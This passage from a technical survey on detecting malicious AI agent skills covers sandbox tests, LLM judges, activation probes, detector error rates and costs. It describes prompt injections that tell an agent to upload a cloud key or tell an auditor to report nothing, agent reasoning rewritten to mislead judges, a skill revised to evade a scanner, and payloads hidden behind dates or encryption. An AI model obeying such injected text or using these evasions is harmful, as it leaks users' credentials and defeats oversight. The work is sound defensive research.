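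The verdict depends on what the judge reads. King and colleagues tested detectors on the agent's side of the session (including the transcript), on the system calls, and on both. For thefts that went through a log file, the average AUROC across ten detectors was 0.59 with the agent's side and 0.98 with the system calls. For an attack that only manipulated retrieved text, the average was 0.91 with the agent's side and 0.70 with the system calls. Judges should usually get both kinds of evidence, shortened because a session in this study produced about 3,500 system events.

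Some benchmarks give the judge even more information. *LivePI* (2026), which tests agents against prompt injection, gives GPT-5.3 the attacker's goal, the user's prompt, every tool call and reply, and any available evidence from the environment. The judge then decides whether the agent followed the attacker and whether the attack achieved its goal. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested judges on similar questions. On 100 hand-labelled records, a majority vote of several models was right 98% of the time about whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and 95% of the time about whether it had completed it.

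Those judges had information about the attacker's goal that someone testing an unknown prompt would lack. Judges that have to look for anything suspicious raise many more false alarms. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a judge that checked an agent's actions one at a time detected 53% of the runs that broke safety rules but also flagged 38% of the safe ones. Showing it three steps at once raised these figures to 58% and 47%, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

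*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) suggests why this happens. Models reading system logs tended to flag harmless events that had odd names or occurred in large numbers, but their explanations of the real attacks they found were mostly accurate. Small models are a particular risk. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model asked to detect agents that cheated on their tasks flagged between 26% and 48% of the honest runs, depending on its instructions and on whether the agent had succeeded.

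### Text that influences the judge

The record includes the attacker's text, which can mislead the judge as well as the agent. In the weather skill's setup note, the attacker might claim that the outside address is an official backup server and that the user has approved the upload. The attacker might also instruct any auditor who reads the record to report no problems. The agent's reasoning can also mislead the judge, because the agent may repeat the attacker's excuse in its own words.

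*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much such reasoning affects judges' verdicts. The researchers took 800 records of agents doing tasks on the web and rewrote the agents' reasoning without changing their actions. This raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress misled the judges more than changing the style of the reasoning did. Warning the judges and giving them more computing time reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

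The remedy is to base the verdict on a completed effect that can be confirmed without relying on the agent's account. *LivePI* instructs its judge not to count an attack as successful just because the injected instruction appears in the record, and SkillSentry's verifier ignores the agent's claims about what it did. A tester can enforce this by requiring the judge to name the log entries that support its verdict and using ordinary code to check that they exist and come from a recorder the agent can't alter. For the weather skill, the entry would be event 5. The program should also keep an exact match on the decoy as a finding when the destination is not approved, even if the judge returns "no finding".

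A judge that must cite evidence can still misinterpret it. Truong-Le and colleagues' full system ends with an AI judge that must cite its sources. The system detected 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. One of the five, research-lookup, needed a key for the online service OpenRouter and sent the key there, which the judge called data exfiltration. The skill's sandbox score was 27.5, below the limit of 35, but the judge gave it a final score of 92. The report also contradicted itself about an installation command, which one finding described as harmless and another as remote code execution. The system is supposed to refer a case to a person after three inconclusive rounds, but it settled all 140 test cases by itself.

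Requiring a completed effect also excludes attacks that the agent refuses. *MalSkillBench* counts refusals for skills that attack through their text. Its judge decides whether the injection changed the agent's behaviour, the agent noticed and refused it, or nothing happened, and either of the first two outcomes confirms the skill as malicious. That is reasonable in a collection whose authors planted the attacks, but an agent may also refuse a harmless request. For an unknown skill, a tester could reserve "malicious" for a completed theft and label a refusal "suspicious" until a reviewer finds the harmful instruction in the skill's files.

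### Signals inside the model

A detector can also examine the model's internal activity and raise an alarm before the theft happens. Chauhan and Revankar, who proposed the decoy formula discussed earlier, built a probe called CIFT that does this in June 2026. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. CIFT reads the activations in the last quarter of the layers to detect when an instruction is steering the model towards a credential.

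It takes the readings at the end of the prompt, after both the secret and the request. The models in question process text from left to right, so the activations at the secret itself cannot reflect a later request to steal it. The probe then compares the readings with their averages on 500 harmless prompts. For each layer, the distance from normal is

d = √( Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² ),

where zᵢ is one of the numbers, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its average and standard deviation on the harmless prompts. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, turns the distances for all the layers into a single score.

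On the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, CIFT reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.73 for a plain search of the model's output for the secret. CIFT wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. Encoding the secret did little to hide the theft, because CIFT's probe takes readings before the model writes anything.

Chauhan and Revankar describe this as a controlled laboratory result. They knew where each credential was, used single prompts rather than long agent runs, and did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. They also call for independent replication, because a score that high can result from a flaw in the test. CIFT needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's servers. A tester could use an open model as the test agent, but the user's model may respond differently.

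In the weather test, the cloud key enters the model's context at event 3, so the probe might raise an alarm before event 4. But the prototype doesn't cover tool calls such as event 4, and the probe would also miss a script that read and sent the key without showing it to the model. Even a correct alarm would show only that the model was about to use a credential, so without a completed effect, it would justify a verdict of "suspicious" at most.

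## How reliable the verdicts are

Researchers measure a detector's error rates on skills they have already labelled as malicious or harmless. How far a user can trust the verdict on an unlabelled skill depends on those error rates, on how common malicious skills are, and on how closely the labelled skills resemble the ones people download.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

A February 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues counted malicious skills in two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Each stage took more effort per skill than the one before and covered fewer skills.

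| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Downloaded the listings of both registries | 98,380 |
| Static filter | Searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns | 4,287 |
| Sandbox | Ran each remaining skill with fake keys in place | 762 |
| Manual review | Judged each skill from its logs, code and documentation | 157 |

The filter searched scripts for text patterns, such as code that reads a variable with "token" in its name, and used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check the written instructions. In the sandbox, each skill ran three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit. A skill went on to review if it sent out a fake key, contacted an address not mentioned in its documentation, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights. Two researchers then judged every skill separately, and it counted as malicious only if both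 thought it was at least probably malicious. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.89).

The registries later removed all 157 skills. This supports the labels, although a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have reported.

The 157 malicious skills are 0.16% of the total. One publisher posted 85 of them, all from a single template that imitated well-known brands, so the figure depends heavily on one campaign. Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills in a sample of 17,022, or 0.49%, which is about three times as high.

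### What the survey could have missed

The filter cleared 94,093 skills, and the survey treated these as probably harmless without running all of them. The filter's patterns came from documented attacks and a pilot study of 200 skills, so a new kind of attack could pass. The only scripts it searched were in Python, JavaScript and shell. It examined text and code separately, so it could miss attacks split between the two, and it could not detect later downloads.

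A little evidence about the cleared skills comes from a test set that Liu and colleagues built. They drew 150 of these skills at random, then read and ran each one. They accepted all 150 as harmless, but only after replacing 12 skills on which the reviewers disagreed. Even if no skills had needed replacing, 150 harmless skills in a row would be consistent with a malicious share of up to 2%, by the rule of three. That is nearly 1,900 skills, twelve times as many as the survey confirmed to be malicious.

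The sandbox stage also missed some malicious skills. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They classed 1.9% as missed attacks that needed more than one session, 4.9% as legitimate security tools, and the other 93.2% as skills with "dormant triggers" that had not activated within 60 seconds. In an appendix, they call this last group dormant malware. If that label is taken literally, about 3,800 more skills would be malicious, and the malicious share would be 4% instead of 0.16%.

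This is hard to believe. None of the three classes fits an ordinary skill that reads its own key and calls its own service, yet the filter's patterns would flag many such skills. The same paper says elsewhere that most of the 605 skills that set off a sandbox alarm without being malicious were harmless tools. Many of the "dormant" skills probably contain code that runs only under certain conditions, but 157 is still best read as a minimum.

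Liu and colleagues also report that 99.6% of their method's alarms are correct, based on a test of 300 skills, half of them malicious. But the malicious half came from their own 157 finds and the harmless half from skills that the filter had already cleared, so the test could not show what the survey had missed. The paper also gives an average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five rounds of testing, or 3 in total among 150 harmless skills. That is a false-positive rate of 2%, so at most 98% of the alarms were correct. This rate does little harm in a test set where half the skills are malicious, but it is a serious problem in a marketplace, where a much smaller share is malicious.

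### Why most alarms would be false

Let q be the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

dq / (dq + f(1 − q)).

On its synthetic benchmark, SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of malicious skills (d) and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones (f). If it ran at those rates on all 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious, it would find about 152 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 1,964 of the 98,223 harmless ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. If it ran only on the 4,287 candidates that the static filter had flagged, it would still find about 152 but raise only about 83 false alarms, and 65% of its alarms would be correct. The share rises because the filter removes most of the harmless skills that SkillDetonate could wrongly flag.

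The calculation assumes that the survey found every malicious skill. If it missed some, more of the alarms on the full set would be correct, but the filter would also have discarded some real attacks, which the 65% figure doesn't reflect.

It also assumes that the false-positive rate is the same among the candidates as among all skills, which is unlikely because the candidates already look suspicious. The survey's sandbox raised an alarm on 605 (15%) of the 4,130 candidates that its reviewers did not confirm as attacks. Of its 762 alarms, 157 (about one in five) led to a confirmed attack. That sandbox used cruder signs than SkillDetonate does, but SkillDetonate's false-positive rate was about the same, 16%, when its developers switched off taint tracking.

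The 2% false-alarm rate is uncertain, since three false alarms in 150 tests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%. The share of alarms on the full set that would be correct falls from 27% at the lowest rate to 3% at the highest. The real uncertainty is even greater, because the 150 tests used only 50 different harmless skills.

The detection rate has much less effect on the share of alarms that are correct. At the 87.6% SkillDetonate achieved on real malicious skills, that share falls only from 7.2% to 6.5%.

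The table applies the same arithmetic to three other detectors, using rates that *MalSkillBench* reports. All three inspect skills without running them. Sentry's scanner and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard use language models, and VirusTotal combines many anti-virus programs. The SkillDetonate rates in the first row come from a different collection, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real finds | False alarms | Correct alarms |
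|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 96.7% | 2.0% | 152 | 1,964 | 7% |
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 136 | 15,225 | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 34 | 98 | 26% |

Although Sentry's scanner had the best F1 score of the twelve configurations in that comparison, more than 99% of its alarms in a marketplace would be false. VirusTotal's alarms would be the most likely to be correct, but it would miss nearly four fifths of the attacks.

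For half of SkillDetonate's alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.15%. To show that a detector is that good, researchers would have to test it on about 1,900 harmless skills without a false alarm. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms for its static analyser, SkillFortify, but it tested only 270 harmless skills, so the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. The researchers had also generated those skills to contain nothing malicious, and they acknowledge that skills from real installations would be a harder test. In *SkillGate* (2026), the detector wrongly flagged 1.13% of 1,500 harmless files. If that rate held for whole skills, the detector would raise about 1,100 false alarms in the registries that Liu and colleagues surveyed.

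The choice of harmless test skills can affect the false-alarm rate more than the choice of detector. With its language model switched on, Cisco's scanner flagged 37% of the 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench* but 67% of the 60 that Truong-Le and colleagues used. The 4,000 are the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* treats the fact that they passed the marketplace's own screening as good evidence that they are harmless. If a few are malicious, some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

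A second detector can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), human reviewers checked marketplace skills that either of two detectors had flagged and found 27 false alarms. Only 3 of these were among the 133 skills that both detectors had flagged, while 20 were flagged by one detector alone and 4 by the other alone. The reviewers put hacking tools for security professionals in a separate class, because whether they are malicious depends on who uses them. Counting those tools as false alarms would raise the false alarm rate.

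Requiring detectors to agree can discard most of the skills they flag, however, because they rarely agree. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on skills from the marketplace skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 72% were flagged by only one, and all five flagged only 33.

The number of false alarms also grows with the marketplaces. Later in 2026, Liu and colleagues found 12.6 times as many skills as they had in January. A 2% false-positive rate on that many skills would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

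### Benchmarks made of attacks that worked

A detection rate depends on which malicious skills are in the test. *MalSkillBench*, which appeared in June 2026, contains 3,944 malicious skills. A language model wrote 3,214 of these, 703 are real, and 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners.

To make the generated skills, the researchers used a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. It took a harmless skill as a template and added an attack based on real malware or known injection texts. An agent then ran the new skill in a sandbox. If the intended harm did not appear, the model received an explanation of what had gone wrong and rewrote the skill, up to three times. The researchers discarded any skill that still failed.

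This gives each label some evidence from a run, and two reviewers who checked 300 of the accepted skills agreed with every label. But the procedure tends to discard the attacks that a sandbox is worst at catching. The benchmark kept 94.5% of the candidates that attacked through code, 75.8% of those that attacked through text, and 62.5% of those that hid the text in comments or invisible characters. It dropped 543 of the 3,757 candidates, and 414 of those were text attacks.

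If a detector that runs skills caught 95% of those kept in the benchmark and none of those discarded, it would detect 81% of all candidates and 72% of candidate text attacks. The true loss is probably smaller, because some discarded skills were broken and would have harmed nobody, although others might have worked with another agent or request. The benchmark also accepts text attacks that the agent noticed and refused, so it includes some that were never carried out.

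A scanner that only reads files gains less from this selection because it does not need the attack to run. Comparisons on *MalSkillBench* therefore tend to favour methods that run the code. Even so, a model reading the files scored slightly better there than SkillSentry.

Two researchers confirmed the 703 real skills by reading their code and text, so the skills didn't have to pass a sandbox test. But Ji and colleagues introduced their own selection by leaving out the 81 skills whose effects they could not reproduce. They argue that these failed for engineering reasons and that SkillDetonate's 87.6% on the other 622 is therefore a lower bound.

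That would be right if a better sandbox caught the 81 missing skills at least as often as the rest, but nobody has tested this. The existing system would detect 78% of all 703 skills if it missed those 81, and 89% if it caught them all. The lower figure is more likely, because a detector that depends on a harmful effect will usually find nothing when the effect doesn't occur.

The real skills are also much alike. Two accounts published 569 of the 703, and 609 serve mainly to install malware. Only 33 directly steal credentials and 18 directly send out data. SkillDetonate's result on them is therefore mostly evidence that it can catch malware installers, and weaker evidence that it can catch the direct theft of a key, as in the weather skill.

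VirusTotal's results show how much such a mixture can mislead. It detected 88% of the real skills but only 22% of the whole benchmark, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would think it one of the best detectors. It recognised 99% of the malware installers but only 3 of the 33 credential stealers.

Error rates don't carry over well between skills and other kinds of prompt either. DataSentinel flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills in *MalSkillBench*. MELON, which did well on simulated office and banking tasks, caught only 14% of the malicious skills. A good result on skills is likewise probably weak evidence that a detector will work on emails or web pages. The share of alarms that are correct would also change if malicious emails are more or less common than malicious skills.

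### An outside test of SandyClaw

*Trust Me, Import This* (May 2026) reports a small test of SandyClaw by researchers outside Permiso. They built five skills, each tuned for a different open model, that lead a coding agent to add a software package of the attacker's choice to the programs it writes. SandyClaw flagged all five as malicious. Three static scanners rated none of them above low risk. Of four tools that use language models to audit skills, one detected all five and the other three detected none.

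Five detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%, even if the five skills are treated as independent. They are hardly independent, because the same method produced all of them. The researchers report no results for harmless skills, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored just as well. They also note that SandyClaw's language-model component may have contributed to the result. The test therefore doesn't show that the detections came from running the skills, especially since one of the language-model auditors did equally well.

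The researchers then revised the skill for one model, using the reasons SandyClaw had given for its verdict. SandyClaw downgraded the new version from "malicious" to "suspicious" and reported its behaviour during the run as benign. The revised skill still worked about two thirds of the time.

This example covers only one skill, so it doesn't show how often such revision succeeds. It does show that the reasons behind a verdict, which help an analyst check it, can also help an attacker who can submit skills. A marketplace that blocks only "malicious" skills would have accepted the revised version, while one that sends "suspicious" skills to a reviewer would have had another chance to catch it.

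### What a clean result means

A clean result multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by (1 − d) / (1 − f), the chance that a malicious skill passes divided by the chance that a harmless one does. With the 96.7% detection rate (d) from SkillDetonate's synthetic benchmark and a 2% false-positive rate (f), a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of about 30. With the 78% detection rate estimated above for all 703 real skills, it cuts them by a factor of only 4 or 5.

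At the lower rate, a clean result reduces the chance that a skill chosen at random from the two registries is malicious from 1 in 627 to roughly 1 in 2,800. For a skill that the static filter had already flagged, the chance falls from 1 in 27 to roughly 1 in 120. The randomly chosen skill is safer mainly because malicious skills are rare, and it was fairly safe before the test. Both calculations use the survey's minimum count, so the real risks may be higher.

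These are averages over many skills. For a particular skill, a clean run shows only that the monitors recognised nothing harmful when this agent used these files with these requests in this environment. Repeated clean runs strengthen that conclusion only for the same conditions, and they don't test instructions the agent never followed. Ji and colleagues describe their system's guarantee as relative to the recorded run, not to the whole skill.

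The verdict also does not cover later versions of the skill. For static scanners, Ji and colleagues suggest recording a fingerprint of a skill's files when checking them and comparing it before every use. The same precaution would tie a sandbox verdict to the files the tester ran. However, it would also block skills that legitimately update themselves, and it would miss changes to anything the skill downloads into memory each time it runs.

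## What a sandbox run costs

Running one skill once in a sandbox takes a few minutes and can cost less than two cents. Human labor costs far more, because people have to check the alarms and build the accounts and services that a realistic test needs.

### The price of one run

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one. Ji and colleagues report that SkillDetonate used about 14,100 tokens and 153 seconds per skill. Cisco's scanner, which only reads the files, used 5,600 tokens and 21 seconds. Running a skill therefore used about two and a half times as many tokens as reading it and took about seven times as long.

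Output tokens (what the model writes) cost more than input tokens (what it reads), so a tester needs the count of each to calculate the price of a run. Ji and colleagues give only the total. Input made up about 96% of the tokens in SkillSentry's tests and 89% in those of *SkillScope* (2026), which describes a tool for finding skills that take more privileges than they need. It is therefore reasonable to assume 90% for SkillDetonate.

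In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed its V4-Pro model at $0.66 per million input tokens and $1.98 per million output tokens outside peak hours. At those prices, a SkillDetonate run costs about 1.1 cents. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026 at $10 and $50, so the same run would cost about 20 cents if Astra used as many tokens.

The machine costs even less. E2B's *calculate sandbox price* lists hourly rates of $0.0504 per virtual processor and $0.0162 per gibibyte of memory. A sandbox with two processors and two gibibytes of memory therefore costs 13.3 cents an hour, or 0.6 cents for 153 seconds.

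Isolation and recording add little time to a run of this length. A sandbox that took five seconds to start would lengthen it by about 3%. AgentLoupe's recording slowed ordinary tasks by at most 8%, which would be about 12 seconds here. Testers can therefore choose between a container and a small virtual machine mainly on security grounds.

### From one skill to a whole registry

The table scales these figures up to the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected and to the 4,287 that their static filter flagged.

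| | All 98,380 skills | 4,287 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.39 billion | 60 million |
| Machine time | 4,180 hours | 182 hours |
| Model cost, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1,100 | $48 |
| Model cost, GPT-6 Astra | $19,400 | $850 |
| Machine cost | $560 | $24 |

With 64 sandboxes running at once, the full set would take about 65 hours. Liu and colleagues' whole survey took about 72 hours on one 64-core server, but they ran only the candidate skills. The registries have since grown 12.6-fold, and running every skill once would now cost about $21,000 with V4-Pro, including the machines.

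SkillSentry costs more because it plans tests for each skill and compares several runs. Li and colleagues measured its token use on 200 skills from each of three collections. It averaged 195,000 tokens per skill on SkillTrustBench, 99,000 on MalSkillBench and 55,000 on HarmfulSkillBench. With V4-Pro, the model they used, that costs 4 to 14 cents per skill. With GPT-6 Astra, the average SkillTrustBench skill would cost $2.23.

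SkillSentry still took less time than SkillDetonate, at 52 to 119 seconds per skill. One likely reason is that SkillSentry simulates its environment with a language model, which uses tokens but avoids SkillDetonate's wait for real software.

### How repetition multiplies the bill

SkillSentry's method requires four runs for each combination of test and random seed, so testing a skill with five tests and three seeds takes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 runs. If each run used as many tokens and as much machine time as a SkillDetonate run, the 60 runs would take 846,000 tokens and two and a half hours. They would cost about $1 with V4-Pro or $12 with GPT-6 Astra.

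That comes to $4,300 or $52,000 for the 4,287 candidates, and $99,000 or $1.2 million for the full set, which would also take nearly 29 years of machine time. Li and colleagues don't report how many tests or seeds they used per skill. Their 195,000 tokens would cover only about 14 SkillDetonate runs, so they probably averaged well below 60 runs per skill.

If all five tests use the same request, they can share the two runs in the ordinary environment. The tester then needs two ordinary runs and ten runs with decoys for each seed, which reduces the total from 60 runs to 36.

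Looking for payloads that rarely fire is also expensive. By the formula for repeated runs, a payload that fires 10% of the time needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of detection, which would cost about 50 cents with V4-Pro and take 74 minutes. One that fires 1% of the time needs 299 runs, which would cost about $5 and take about 13 hours. A bank could easily afford 299 runs for a skill it plans to give to all its staff, but running all 98,380 skills that many times would cost about half a million dollars.

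Providers offer a discount on input they have recently processed, which helps with repeated runs. An agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so much of its input can qualify. DeepSeek charges a thirtieth of the normal price for this cached input, and OpenAI charges a tenth for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic charges a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. If all of SkillSentry's input had qualified, its cost per skill would have fallen from 14 cents to about 2 cents. The true cost is between these figures, since new text is always charged at full price.

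Cached prices apply only while the beginning of the input stays the same. Shuffling the agent's tool list between runs, which removes one source of bias, can therefore cancel much of the discount.

Testers who can wait may also pay less. DeepSeek charges double for seven hours each weekday, and a registry can schedule its tests outside those hours. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests if the tester accepts a wait of up to two hours, and 40% off for a wait of up to eight. These discounts suit a judge that reads a finished record in one request, but not a test agent that needs each reply before it can take the next step. With waits of up to eight hours per reply, a ten-step run could take as long as 80 hours.

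### Reviewers and test accounts

Liu and colleagues had two people review each of 762 skills, for a total of 1,524 reviews. Chen and colleagues had three people review each of 1,427 skills, for a total of 4,281. Neither team reports how long the reviews took. If a review takes half an hour and a reviewer costs $50 an hour, Liu and colleagues' reviews would have cost about $38,000. Running SkillDetonate with V4-Pro on every candidate in their survey would cost $72 in total.

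False alarms add more to the budget than tokens do. At its benchmark error rates, SkillDetonate would raise about 2,100 alarms on the full set, most of them false. Reviewing each alarm twice would cost about $106,000, compared with less than $1,700 for the runs themselves. The wages and review times are assumptions, but even one 15-minute review of each alarm would cost $26,000 in total.

On the same assumptions, each false alarm costs $50, so lowering the false-positive rate by one percentage point saves about 50 cents for every harmless skill tested. SkillSentry costs about 12 cents more per skill than SkillDetonate, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the false-positive rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

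Running every skill in a registry sixty times, at a total of $1 per skill, is harder to justify, because eliminating a 2% false-positive rate altogether would save only about $1 per skill. It makes more sense to run each skill once and do the sixty runs only for those that raise an alarm. Sixty runs on each of 2,100 flagged skills would cost about $2,100 and break even if they spared reviewers about 43 false alarms.

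Accounts and services are expensive because somebody has to set up each one. If an engineer spent two days building a stand-in for one service, at the same $50 an hour, it would cost $800. Shared among 500 skills that use the service, that comes to $1.60 per skill, almost a hundred times the cost of a run. Few testers would build a stand-in for a service that only one skill uses, so a payload that depends on that service would probably go undetected, as some payloads did in Ji and colleagues' tests.

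Small testers also face fixed fees. E2B's *Billing & limits* lists a professional plan at $150 a month before usage, about six times the $24 of machine time it would take to run the 4,287 candidates once. The free plan's $100 of credit would cover that round if the tester can accept its limits on simultaneous sandboxes.

### How long a run must last

A longer run gives a payload more time to act, but the tester can check fewer skills a day. Time limits range from 60 seconds in Liu and colleagues' survey to 15 minutes for SkillDetonate.

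*Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) measured what extra time adds by recording the system calls and executed code of malware samples. Most samples ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten. Most of the behaviour appeared in the first two minutes, along with 98% of the basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) that ran at all. A detector trained on the recordings was also most accurate with the data from those two minutes.

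The 98% covers only code that ran during the test, so it excludes a payload set to run days later. The result shows that minutes three to ten add little, but two minutes may still miss much of what a program can do.

Two minutes is also too short a limit for an agent. Unlike a malware sample, which starts work at once, an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. SkillDetonate's average session lasted 153 seconds, so a 120-second limit would probably cut off many agents before they finished the user's task. It would be better to let the agent finish and then keep recording for two more minutes, in case a script is still running in the background.

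Waiting for a delayed payload costs little because an idle agent uses no tokens. Two extra minutes of machine time cost 0.4 cents, and ten extra minutes for each of the 4,287 candidates would cost about $95 in total. E2B doesn't charge for a paused sandbox, but nothing runs during a pause, so pausing won't expose a delayed payload.

### Testing fewer skills

Filtering out skills that look harmless seems to save the most. If the filter costs nothing, the average cost per skill is

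p × c,

where p is the share of skills that the filter passes on and c is the cost of a sandbox run. Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, describe a nearly free filter. It uses about 60 text rules along with checks of the code and the skill's description, and no language model. On a $440 single-board computer, it went through 49,592 skills in 31 minutes and passed on 13.86% of them. With SkillDetonate as the next stage, the average cost would be about 0.14 × 1.7 = 0.24 cents per skill. Hou and Yang's own later stages only read the skill, with several language models, and cost about 4 cents for each skill that reaches them.

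Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that passed on only 4.4% of skills, but it had GPT-5.2 read each skill's instructions. They don't report how many tokens this took. If it took as many as Cisco's scanner uses, the filter alone would have used 551 million tokens, nine times as many as SkillDetonate would need for the skills that passed. The filter would then reduce total token use by 56%, rather than the 96% calculated without counting the filter's own tokens. Such a filter mainly saves reviewers' time, because fewer harmless skills reach the sandbox, where they can raise false alarms.

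If the filter misses a malicious skill, later stages can't catch it. Hou and Yang set their threshold low for this reason, and all 55 malicious skills in their test collection passed through to the next stage. But they chose the threshold after seeing those skills' scores. Even if they had chosen it beforehand, passing all 55 would be consistent with a true miss rate of 5%.

The loss is far worse when attackers disguise their skills. SkillDetonate can detect most of the disguised skills in Ji and colleagues' tests, but only about a tenth of them would reach the sandbox if a marketplace used Cisco's scanner as a filter. Ji and colleagues still recommend static scanning as a cheap pre-filter, which seems too generous given their own results.

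Testers can limit the damage by also running a random sample of the skills that the filter clears. For the registries Liu and colleagues surveyed, a 1% sample would be about 940 skills and cost $16. A sample this size would quickly show if the filter had missed a large campaign, but even if it found nothing, up to 300 of the cleared skills could still be malicious.

Storing verdicts saves money without leaving any skill untested. A marketplace tests a skill once, and every later user looks up the result. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) measured average lookup times of 51 to 157 milliseconds across four record systems, so a lookup is about 1,000 to 3,000 times faster than a SkillDetonate run. A verdict covers only the files tested, so the marketplace has to pay for a new test of each version. Ideally, it would also retest skills whenever it adopts a better test agent.

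Reviewers may want to apply one skill's verdict to its near-copies. *SkillTrace* (2026) describes a system for finding reused skills. Processing each skill when it enters the registry takes about 26 seconds and costs about one cent. After that, the system compares any two skills in about a tenth of a second without using a model. This would help reviewers with a campaign such as the 85 malicious skills that one publisher made from a single template.

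However, a clean verdict on one skill should never be reused for a near-copy. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill whose text was 98.3% identical to the original. Three added lines made the agent run a "backup" script that silently uploaded the user's files.

Stopping a run as soon as a decoy reaches an unapproved address saves little machine time, because so few skills are malicious. If 157 of 98,380 skills are malicious, the saving can't be much more than 0.16%. Stopping early can also lose evidence, such as the address of a second server that the payload would have contacted later.

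Larger savings would have to come from clearing harmless skills early, which is riskier. Hou and Yang tried using a small statistical model to skip further analysis of both obvious attacks and harmless skills. Flagging obvious attacks this way cut the later stages' work by 32% on their test collection but added two false alarms. They gave up on the shortcut for harmless skills because every threshold they tried missed attacks by authors absent from the training data.

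Testers can reduce the number of sandbox runs as much as they like by testing a smaller sample. Chen and colleagues sampled a tenth of the marketplace they studied because covering all of it was infeasible. This was a sensible way to estimate how common leaks are, but it protects few users, because at the rate they found, the untested nine tenths would contain about 750 more malicious skills.

### Checks before installation and checks on live text

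Ji and colleagues consider SkillDetonate's overhead acceptable for an offline check run once per skill. Someone installing a skill can wait two and a half minutes, but usually doesn't have to, because the marketplace can test the skill before listing it.

An agent often reads text that arrived moments earlier, so testing that text delays its answer. If the agent read ten web pages to answer a question, and each page led it to the next, testing every page for 153 seconds would add about 25 minutes. A page or email without scripts would probably need a shorter run, though nobody has published comparable timings. Even at 15 seconds per page, the tests would add two and a half minutes.

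A company whose staff receive 100,000 emails a day would need about as many runs each day as it takes to test both registries once. At a 2% false-positive rate, its security team would face about 2,000 false alarms a day. Reusing stored verdicts would help with newsletters and mass mailings, but less with personal emails, most of which have only a few recipients, or with websites, which can show each visitor a different page.

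Live defences therefore have to use far fewer resources per item. *SkillShield* (2026) proposes adding about 2,400 tokens of security instructions to a coding agent's prompt. A ten-step session uses 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the instructions add 2.4% to 12%, with no extra model call. But the agent may ignore them, and the paper recommends them only as a low-overhead first layer. Monitors that check each action, such as MELON, give stronger protection but add overhead at every step.

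A company can still use full sandbox runs for a small part of its live traffic. Many companies already open email attachments in a sandbox, and their staff tolerate the delay. The same could work for messages that would lead an agent to do something hard to undo, such as making a payment or sharing a confidential folder, where a wait of a few minutes is acceptable.

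## Attacks that stay quiet during the test

Suppose the weather skill's setup note told the agent to upload the cloud key only if the user worked for a bank, or only after 1 March. A test in February with a fictional freelancer as the user would record only a forecast. Payloads can also fail to run by chance or because the test agent refuses, and in those cases another run or another model may trigger them, but a payload with a condition won't run until a test happens to meet that condition.

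### Waiting for a date, a user or a file

If a payload waits for a date, the tester can set the sandbox's clock forward. But the tester has to guess the date, and the payload can read the true time from almost any web server's reply. A wrong clock also breaks ordinary software. Websites prove their identity with certificates that expire, so a sandbox set a year ahead will reject many genuine sites.

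Waiting out a 30-day delay in a sandbox with two processors costs about $96 per skill at E2B's prices, while the attacker can make the delay longer for free. Some delays also can't be skipped, because the malware is doing work it needs to finish. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) describes a payload encrypted with a weak key that the malware has to find by trial and error.

The attack may instead run only for certain users or on certain machines, such as those with an administrator's login, a cryptocurrency wallet or an account with a certain service. The tester can prepare machines that appear to belong to different people and run the skill on each. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2^10 = 1,024 machines, which would cost about $17 per skill at 1.7 cents a run. If the attack depends on only one or two of those features, six well-chosen machines are enough, because they can include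 every combination of any two features. A payload that needs three features at once may not run on any of the six, and one that needs a feature the tester didn't think of will not run either.

Reading a skill's files first narrows the search for the condition that triggers an attack, so Li and colleagues use those files to choose the decoys that SkillSentry plants. This works only if the tester can read the condition. An attacker can prevent that by encrypting the payload with a key derived from the intended victim's machine. The tester can then see that something is encrypted, but not what it does or whose machine would decrypt it.

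### Forcing a program through its branches

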